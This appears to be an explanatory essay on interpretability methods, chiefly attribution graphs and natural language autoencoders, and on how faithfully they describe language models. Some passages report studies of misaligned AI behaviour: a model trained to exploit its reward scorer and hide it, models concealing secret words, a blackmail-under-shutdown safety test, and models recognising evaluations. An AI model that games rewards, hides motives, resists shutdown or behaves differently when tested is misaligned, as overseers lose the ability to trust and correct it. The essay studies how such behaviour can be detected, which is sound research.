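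Suppose the dictionary holds the three directions from the two-neuron example, for French, law and date. The autoencoder rebuilds the activation for a French text exactly. A French legal text has the activation (0.5, 0.87), and the autoencoder scores it as 0.5 for French and 0.5 for law. These are the right features, but the rebuilt activation is (0.25, 0.43), half the length of the original. The missing half is the reconstruction error. Researchers usually compare squared lengths, and by that measure the error is a quarter of the original.

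A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer holds, but not how the layer computed it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used transcoders, which predict the output of a block of neurons from the block's input. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the model's activation at one layer and can contribute to the neurons' output at that layer and all later ones:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + D_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

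Here x_ℓ is the model's activation at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists how strongly each feature is active, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of the neurons. Training sets the matrices E and D. JumpReLU replaces every value below a threshold with zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active at each token (a word or piece of a word).

The replacement model uses these features in place of Haiku's neurons and keeps its attention layers. It tends to drift from the original because an error at one layer alters the input to the next. The researchers build a local version for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, measure the difference between the features' prediction and the neurons' real output at each layer, and add that difference back as an error term. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws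 on earlier ones, at their values from that run.

On that prompt, the local version gives exactly the same output as the original, but this is no evidence that it works the same way, because the error terms correct for whatever the rest of it gets wrong.

### From features to a graph

Once the attention patterns are fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier features and error terms. For example, if a Dallas feature has a strength of 2 and its connection to a Texas feature has a weight of 3, the Dallas feature adds 6 to the Texas feature's input. Each contribution is an arrow in the graph.

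Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes and arrows that influence the output least. Its default settings typically leave a tenth of the nodes and one arrow in 500. Ameisen and colleagues show how much this removal loses for a prompt that the model completes with an acronym. Their completeness score is the share of the nodes' input, weighted by each node's importance, that the graph accounts for. Error terms and removed nodes lower the score.

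| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

To label a feature, the researchers read passages in which it is active, check which words it makes more likely, and look at what it connects to. They then group features with similar roles by hand, because many features are more specific than the concept of interest. When Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", they found no feature that was active for all twelve, only "say during" features that were each active for some of them.

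### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might do this by first identifying the state as Texas, or by using a memorised link between the two cities. In the graph, a group of Dallas features leads to a group of Texas features, while features for the word "capital" lead to a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital. These two paths meet in features that promote the word "Austin". A direct path also runs from Dallas to Austin, so the graph contains both the two-step method and a shortcut.

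After fixing their labels and groups, Lindsey and colleagues tested this on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

They next ran the prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and found a matching graph, with California in place of Texas. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, although some needed a stronger intervention.

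"The model gets from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin" is therefore a good candidate for a faithful account, though it is incomplete because it omits the shortcut. The swap shows that the Texas step can control the answer, but not how much the shortcut contributes when nobody intervenes.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

For 36 + 59, the graph has parallel paths for the sum's approximate size and its last digit. On the first kind of path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

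Suppressing the features for the final 6 made Haiku answer 98, and suppressing those for the final 9 made it answer 91. In both cases the last digit changed and the tens digit stayed the same, as expected from the account. But the account can't be used to predict the new digit. Ameisen and colleagues note that 98 ends in the last digit of 9 + 9, but by the same reasoning the other answer should have been 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

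Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had done the sum. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But their graph for the answer in this longer conversation contained the same features as before. The memorised 6 + 9 fits the model's description, but nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying. The graph is incomplete, so it can't rule out a carrying step. Still, the rough-size path supplies the tens digit without one, and suppressing that path doesn't affect the last-digit path. The model's reply is plausible but, as far as anyone can tell, a false account of its computation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add by a separate process.

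The addition table's entry for 6 + 9 also became active in text with no explicit sum, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal started in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 + 9, the model's predicted year changed to 1998. This supports the label much more strongly than another sum would have, because the effect matched the label in a very different kind of text.

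Features are unusually easy to label in arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and the plots showed that some of the labels they had based on sample texts were wrong. For example, they had labelled the 6 + 9 feature as responding to any sum ending in 5. Nobody can list every possible input for a feature about refusing requests, so similar mistakes there could easily go unnoticed.

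Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent a number by its size and its remainders, which fits the clock method from modular addition. Ameisen and colleagues regard their own features as essentially rough and precise versions of that method, but some of these features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, do not fit a description in terms of rotations.

### What goes missing at each step

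The published figures come from two models, Haiku and a smaller research model with 18 layers.

| Step | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the neurons' outputs from features | Haiku | Error of 21.7 per cent, where 0 is perfect |
| Rebuild the neurons' outputs from features | 18-layer model | Error of about 11.5 per cent |
| Run the replacement model without error terms | 18-layer model | Same next token as the original for 50 per cent of prompts |
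| Trace the output back to the prompt, in one example | 18-layer model | 61 per cent of the influence starts in the prompt and 39 per cent in error terms |
| Prune the graph with default settings | Not specified | About 20 per cent less of the behaviour explained |
| Read the graph | Haiku | Satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried |

These figures measure different things, so they can't be multiplied into an overall score. The 50 per cent figure comes from a fairly hard test, since Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident. The last figure is Lindsey and colleagues' rough estimate. They add that their published examples are successes and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

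Some failures are easy to trace to the method. Given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly answered "B". The graph attributes this to a feature that marks the right option, but doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as right. The model does this through its attention patterns, which the method copies from the original model without explaining. Another prompt used scrambled spelling to ask for malicious software, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not find out what triggered the refusal.

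The graph shows only active features, so it can also miss a step that works by keeping a feature inactive. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features, which lead the model to say it can't answer. To explain an invented answer, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features stayed inactive, and they have to know which inactive features to look for.

Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to attention patterns, which it explains by interactions between pairs of features. This fills part of the gap, but OpenAI researchers who reviewed the extension say that it does not usually produce simple circuits, because attention may be spread over many heads at once.

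### Whether the features belong to the model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that sparse autoencoders often learn different features when their training starts from different random numbers. If training uncovered the features a model really uses, different starting points should lead to the same set of features. Two autoencoders trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their 131,000 features. Autoencoders with fewer features, trained on the smaller model Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

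Many features that appeared only once were still easy to label. One responded to abbreviations of country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well where it would be active. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less discouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a typical feature reappeared in about three-quarters of the other autoencoders. Most features reappeared in nearly all of them or in hardly any. Removing the stable features harmed the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to superficial things such as punctuation and word fragments.

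The unstable features changed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space, so they were not just noise. Similarly, two surveyors could map a field using different axes, one north and east, the other north-east and north-west, and give different coordinates for the same gate. Different sets of features can accurately describe the same activations, but the data don't justify a graph that presents one set as the model's own steps.

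A readable label is weak evidence of what a network has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and others, in which autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights still yielded features with plausible labels. Those transformers had learned nothing, so the apparent meanings, like the perfect alignment scores on untrained Pythia models, must come from another source, such as patterns in the text or generous labelling.

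These studies concern sparse autoencoders, and cross-layer transcoders might be more or less stable. The evidence for the Dallas features goes beyond their labels, because changing the features changed Haiku's answer as predicted.

Researchers still use these tools. Anthropic released code for making the graphs on open models in May 2025, and researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a site that hosts the graphs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), an informal report from June, describes sparse autoencoders as valuable for finding worrying behaviour in the company's models. But even a short conversation can produce thousands or millions of feature activations, and many of the features, such as those for syntax, are "boring".

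One remedy being tested is to average the activations over a whole turn of conversation before looking for features. Another Claude model, acting as judge, preferred the averaged features as a description of the turn 77 per cent of the time. But this shorter account contained less detail. The judge could pick out the right turn from ten in only 74 per cent of cases using the averaged features, compared with 95 per cent using the ordinary ones.

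### Does the graph explain only the substitute?

Critics can accept everything in a graph and still deny that it describes Haiku. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), which is mainly about a later method, compares the replacement model to a laboratory animal that stands in for another species. The graph explains the replacement model, and it holds for Haiku only if the two models work alike, which matching outputs can't establish.

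Ameisen and colleagues describe a case where the more readable graph may well be less faithful. They asked an 18-layer model to complete "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merges such repeated steps into one, which makes its graph much easier to read. If the original model has this chain of reinforcement, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model gets to "Denmark".

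Šekrst and Geld themselves point out in reply that the researchers measured the effects of their interventions in the original model. Haiku itself answered "Sacramento", which there would have been no reason to expect if the graph had described only the substitute. Šekrst and Geld think this reduces the problem without removing it, since the features the researchers changed still come from the transcoder.

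The reply is stronger here than for the alignment maps used on the Pythia models, which could learn the required answers in training. The transcoder was trained only to imitate Haiku's neurons, not to make swapping Texas for California produce "Sacramento".

But the researchers often set features to a negative multiple of their normal value, because setting them to zero changed too little, and they usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. An ordinary prompt would not produce such values, so the results are better evidence for the direction of an influence than for its size. Some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions is also automatic. When the graph has an arrow from one feature to another, suppressing the first will almost always weaken the second, because the arrow comes from the same fixed weights that carry the intervention. Only effects further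 along the path, especially those on the model's output, really test the graph.

Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first from the original model. They also made the same change to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting shifts in activations had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, and larger dictionaries did not help. A graph is therefore more trustworthy for short chains of influence than for long ones, unless someone has tested the long ones separately.

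### Networks trained to be readable

The substitute would be unnecessary if the original network were readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to train readable networks at OpenAI. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

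The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it when every activation outside the circuit was replaced with its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predict text equally well.

One circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. The circuit does the task almost perfectly by itself, and performance collapses without it. To test the circuit,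 the researchers replaced the rest of the model with average values, which they agree is an imperfect test. As with GPT-2, another replacement method might give a different result.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model omit the second bracket. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a new kind of mistake is a harder test of an account than reproducing correct answers.

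Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. At a fixed size, making a model sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making the model larger can improve both, but the researchers have not kept models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

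OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even the small models' computation remain uninterpreted. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and in harder tasks they still found concepts spread over several nodes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since reported that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

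To explain a dense model this way, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They found a node in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, changed it, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second task, where the model has to choose between a colon and a new line. Because the sparse model is also a substitute, an account of its circuit needs to be tested on the dense model, just as Haiku's graphs need to be tested on Haiku.

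## Natural language autoencoders, which put activations into English

Researchers have to label an attribution graph's features and group them by hand before anyone can read the graph. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), that translates an activation directly into English sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained NLAs for three Claude models and used them to investigate odd behaviour in one, Claude Opus 4.6, before its release. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text.

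An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. A sparse autoencoder compresses an activation into a few active features, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses it into a few short paragraphs. If a second model can rebuild the activation from those paragraphs, they must contain much of the information in the activation. Later experiments showed that the paragraphs can still be false.

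### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study.

The activation verbalizer is a language model that describes an activation in English. Its prompt asks for the description and contains a placeholder token. A language model normally begins by converting each token of its prompt into a list of numbers. The researchers replace the placeholder's numbers with the activation, multiplied by a fixed factor, and the verbalizer writes four or five snippets about the activation.

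The activation reconstructor has to recover the activation from this text alone. It keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. After it processes the text, a simple learned formula converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

Both models train to reduce the same error:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the text, and AR(z) is the reconstruction. To get the error for one activation, we subtract AR(z) from h position by position, square the differences and add them up. If h is (1, 0) and AR(z) is (0.8, 0.3), the error is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13.

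One round of training goes like this:

1. Run the original model on some text and record its activations at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. Have the verbalizer describe each activation.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description back into an activation, and measure the error.
4. Adjust the reconstructor's weights to reduce the error.
5. Adjust the verbalizer's weights so that descriptions with small errors become more likely.

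The last step uses reinforcement learning, in which training reinforces a model's attempts that earn a high reward. The verbalizer chooses its words partly by chance, so training can't trace the error back through the text to the verbalizer's weights the way it could within a single network.

This error could be just as small if the verbalizer wrote gibberish and the reconstructor learned to decode it. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this with a warm start and a penalty.

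For the warm start, the researchers cut passages off at random points and gave them to Claude Opus 4.5. They asked it which four or five features a language model would use to predict the next words, and what the model must be "thinking about" at that point. One passage, about a political purge in sixteenth-century Korea, broke off in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude's answer described a formal historical chronicle and noted that the title needed finishing. The verbalizer then learned to produce such answers from the activations at the ends of the passages, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the answers. Because Claude saw only the passages and never the activations, an NLA starts out by learning to write what another model would expect the activations to contain.

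During reinforcement learning, the penalty reduces the verbalizer's reward as its next-word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. Šekrst and Geld point out that the NLA's fluent English comes from the warm start and this penalty, since reconstruction alone would not ensure it.

### How much of the activation comes back

The error L is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

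FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) ÷ (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. In the two-neuron example, the activations for French, law and date have a mean of (0, 0), and each is at a squared distance of 1 from it. If an NLA rebuilds the activations for French and law exactly but returns (0, 0) for date, the squared errors are 0, 0 and 1. They average 0.33, so the FVE is 0.67. It would also be 0.67 if the NLA missed all three activations by a squared distance of 0.33. An NLA that fails completely on some inputs can therefore have the same FVE as one that is slightly wrong on all of them.

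The warm start usually brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds roughly the same amount, so progress slows. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

The missing 20 to 40 per cent may include details the verbalizer left out, details in the text that the reconstructor failed to use, or parts of the activation that have no good description in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a hidden backdoor, which behave differently when a secret trigger appears. Such a model may be unable to describe its trigger even when other methods can detect it. The missing part may still be important, because a small part of an activation may determine the model's answer.

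FVE compares lists of numbers and doesn't measure whether the text's claims are true, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the sentences are true. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than the NLAs for the two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether the text contained information that the researchers expected to find in the activations.

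### Evidence that the text describes something real

Lindsey and colleagues had already found that Claude Haiku 3.5 represents possible rhymes before it begins a line of verse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally follows this with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

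To test this, the researchers replaced every rabbit in the text with a mouse, "habit" with "house", and the carrots with cheese. They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to Opus's activation at the line break. When they added enough of it, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

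In a stricter version of the experiment, the researchers replaced Opus's activation entirely with the reconstruction from the edited text, and the rhyme did not change. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. So the edited text yields a direction that can push Opus toward a new rhyme, but there is less evidence that the activation at this layer normally determines the rhyme.

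In another experiment, Opus's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but a user asked for an odd one. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's text and added the resulting difference to the activation, Opus gave odd numbers more often. Adding a random direction had less effect. This is better evidence than the mouse edit because the changed text did not name the desired answer, whereas adding a "mouse" direction might make the model write "mouse" whatever it had planned. But the behaviour was fragile, and the experiment apparently could not be repeated on the public version of the model.

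The most convincing case concerns early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the NLA's text described the user as a non-native speaker whose first language was Russian, well before the message mentioned vodka. Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. Across five conversations, each with a different language, the NLA's text repeatedly mentioned the language Opus was about to use and rarely any other. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. Nobody had proposed this explanation beforehand, and the faulty data existed independently of the NLA.

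The NLA also helped in an audit with a known answer. Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scores its responses, and to conceal this. According to Anthropic, an automated auditor with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word. They gave NLAs the difference between each model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models.

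The text might still have contained a private code that only the reconstructor could decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training, so the reconstructor must have relied mainly on the text's ordinary meaning. Private codes remain possible, though. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on synthetic stories with known contents. In every ordinary run, the NLA developed false wording that its own reconstructor relied on but a separately trained one mostly did not.

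### False claims about the input

The NLA's text for the rabbit poem included the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which is not in the prompt. Such confabulations are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split NLA texts into claims and compare each with the model's input. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even as the FVE rose.

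Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about specifics. For Opus 4.6, the input supported 64 per cent of claims about its theme, 28 per cent of claims about named things such as people, and 24 per cent of claims about finer details. The false claims were usually still related to the subject. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA named a real chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore recommend reading the texts for repeated themes and checking anything important by another method.

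The rate of false claims stayed flat, though it should have fallen if reconstruction rewarded truth. To see what the reconstructor relied on, the researchers deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld argue that this ordering reflects how close each claim is to the subject, and that true claims matter most only because they tend to be closest. The flat rate of false claims fits their explanation.

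Dingeto found something similar by altering 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in texts from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2 per cent of them. This is a lower bound, because the test also missed most of the information in a control where the topic was known to be present. But masking the content words made the reconstruction collapse, so it evidently depended mostly on the general subject.

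*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) compared true and false texts directly, also for a Qwen2.5-7B NLA. The reconstructor turned each text into an activation, and the test was which came closest to the real one. The original text came closer than texts written for other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives changed a single claim, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the original came closest only 60.2 per cent of the time, and the margin of error includes the 50 per cent expected by chance. Denamganaï had to assume that the original text was true, which it might not have been.

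Replacing one word moved the reconstruction by an average of 1.6 degrees, but the reconstruction was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation, so training barely penalizes the verbalizer for one wrong word. In many cases the activation may not determine the detail at all. Dingeto found that simpler methods could not recover most of the missing specifics from the Qwen activations either. A verbalizer that has learned to write detailed English might then supply a detail that fits the theme.

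### An NLA that started from falsehoods

In the summer of 2026, another group tested how much an NLA depends on the guesses from Claude that start its training. They used Anthropic's released code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the descriptions used in the warm start.

The researchers began with harmless nonsense, adding "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description, as the Roman senator Cato supposedly did to his speeches. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, about an eighth of the training. The researchers then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. After 200 steps, only 0.6 per cent of the descriptions mentioned Carthage. Descriptions have limited space, and words that are the same for every activation don't help to reconstruct any particular one.

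False descriptions were a harder test. The group asked Claude to identify the relevant features of each passage and then write something related but untrue. For example, given a passage about Latin American textile art, Claude claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. The group then ran the trained NLAs on 1,000 new passages and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge each claim, giving partial credit to those that were partly right. They called a claim "plausible" if it was true of the passage, because nobody could tell whether it was true of the model's computation.

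| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when the reconstructor read Claude's descriptions, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE of the finished NLA | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the passage, after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the passage, finished NLA | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods learned to reconstruct activations almost as well as the normal NLA, but more than 99 per cent of its claims were still false. Training improved the normal NLA's reconstructions but made its claims less truthful. The two NLAs differed by only 0.02 in FVE, even though the normal one made true claims about ten times as often, so FVE would have been little help in choosing the more truthful one.

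One explanation is that a small part of the text holds most of the information used to reconstruct the activation. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and the NLA continued to do so. When a passage about exercise machines broke off at "a manual exer", both NLAs ended their texts with the fragment "exer", although the normal one described marketing for rehabilitation equipment and the other described a book. The group then trained an NLA using only the last paragraph of each of Claude's descriptions, which was about the final token. It reached an FVE of 0.67 with fewer training steps. In a quick experiment, an NLA that started by trying to quote the last 64 tokens also reached 0.67. It got most of the words wrong but the final token right, and it often kept the subject or tone.

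The false claims may also have carried information. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese villages for passages about textiles and medieval monks for passages about beer, a reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the kind of false claim. The text would then be a code written in readable English. The group did not test how much this contributed.

These experiments used one small, rather old model and 20,000 documents, so the figure of 7.6 per cent can't be applied to Claude. Anthropic's own run on Qwen used five times as many documents and reached an FVE of 0.75. The Opus 4.6 NLA made true claims far more often, even though its FVE was only 0.61. A larger model with more data might also correct a false start more fully. But one example is enough to show that an NLA can reconstruct activations well while nearly everything it writes about the input is false.

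### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction rewards an NLA text for picking out the right activation but doesn't check what the text claims the activation does. A description can identify the right thing and still be partly false. Suppose a host tells a guest to look for "the man in the red hat, who is waiting for his brother". The guest can find the man by his hat even if he is actually waiting for a bus.

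They imagine an explanation claiming that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and reflects the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the words "sorry" and "unfortunately". If we replace the claim about softening bad news with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score changes only as far as the new words change the reconstruction. A false explanation will therefore score as well as a true one if their words produce a similar reconstruction. The Dallas experiment on Haiku, by contrast, tested what the Texas step does by swapping Texas for California.

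Šekrst and Geld's argument is right about the score, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that nothing in the training objective requires the text to be true. The false-start experiment gives the argument more support than it needs. Šekrst and Geld mostly assume that the part of a text that identifies an activation is true, but the Qwen NLA identified activations with descriptions of the input that were mostly false.

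The obvious objection to the view that an NLA's text only points at a state is that changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the text changed which numbers Opus chose. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word points to a different region of the activation space, and the reconstructor produces an activation from that region. This shows that the word picks out a state that affects the model's choice. That state might be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to produce certain answers, since all of these might respond to the edit in the same way. They add that the researchers learned about the effect from Opus's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score.

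With this reply, Šekrst and Geld keep their claim about the score, but they concede that we have some evidence for an NLA text as an explanation once an edit has changed the model's behaviour as the text would lead us to expect. They propose making this test routine. Researchers would edit only the clause about what a state does. If the reconstruction didn't change, they would mark the clause as unverified. If it did, they would add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the behaviour changed as they would expect from the clause.

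Even a false explanation could pass this test. The reconstructor can turn "mouse" into a mouse direction whether or not the original text was right about the rabbit, and adding that direction may produce "mouse". The published edit also changed every mention of the animal, so we can't tell whether it altered a plan to end the line with "rabbit" or just the subject of the poem.

A better test would use two explanations that identify the same state but predict different behaviour. At the line break, the activation might represent that the poem is about a rabbit, or that the next line will end with "rabbit". Researchers could change "rabbit" to "mouse" only in the clause about the ending. If the activation holds a plan, the rhyme should change while the rabbit stays in the poem. Changing only the clause about the subject should change the subject and keep the rhyme. If both edits make mentions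 of mice more likely everywhere, the experiment doesn't support the claim about planning. Researchers should also try the same edits on prose about rabbits, where the model has no rhyme to plan.

Researchers could run the test without the reconstructor. They would take Opus's real activation from the line break of a poem it was about to end with "mouse" and put it into the rabbit poem. If the rhyme changed, that would show that the activation at that layer helps determine it. If it didn't, the NLA might have found information about the rhyme that the model doesn't use there. The failed replacement in Opus raises this possibility, although an imperfect reconstruction could also explain the failure.

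Whether an NLA's text is faithful matters most when nobody can check its claims against the input. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 has the chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In a case where it declined and never mentioned being tested, the NLA's text included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic reports signs of test awareness in 16 per cent of conversations in a test of destructive coding and on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, compared with under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. A conversation counted if any one of 50 NLA texts, taken from random tokens in the model's responses, suggested awareness of a test, so these figures don't measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested.

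Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the signs usually became rarer when they made the test prompts more realistic. The signs became more common when the researchers pushed the activations toward a direction taken from prompts that mention testing. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but say it might represent artificial wording or the format of a benchmark. Their caution has some support in the original study, where the NLA flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and in both the user was designing evaluations. The topic alone may have triggered the flags.

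Here too, researchers could look for cases in which the explanations lead to different predictions. For example, a real user might paste in a question that looks exactly like a benchmark item, or a realistic task might come with a credible note that it is only a test. If the NLA detects a belief about being tested, it should flag the second case more often than the first. The researchers would then have to change the state and see whether the model acts as though its belief had changed. Fraser-Taliente et al. and Denamganaï checked individual claims only against the input, so their error rates are little guide to the accuracy of claims about a model's beliefs.

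### Asking an activation a question

Users of an NLA can't choose what the verbalizer writes about. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a related tool that lets users ask questions, such as whether a text is in French. An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers in words. It builds on LatentQA, which trained models on questions whose answers researchers already knew. For example, a conversation might begin with an instruction to discuss quantum paradoxes. The oracle has to answer a question about what the assistant does, using only activations from the conversation.

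Oracles therefore learn from correct answers, unlike NLAs. But researchers want to use oracles on questions they can't already answer, and they can't write training examples for those. *Activation Oracles* reports some success in using oracles this way, including answers about information that a model had learned in further training and that did not appear in the conversation.

An oracle can also guess from the question. If we ask whether a model thinks its user is Russian, a "yes" might come from the question, whereas the Opus NLA mentioned Russian unprompted. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their own verbalizers into oracles, simple rewording shifted the scores by up to 10 per cent. One oracle, asked about a request involving electronic locks, invented a story about memorable brand names.

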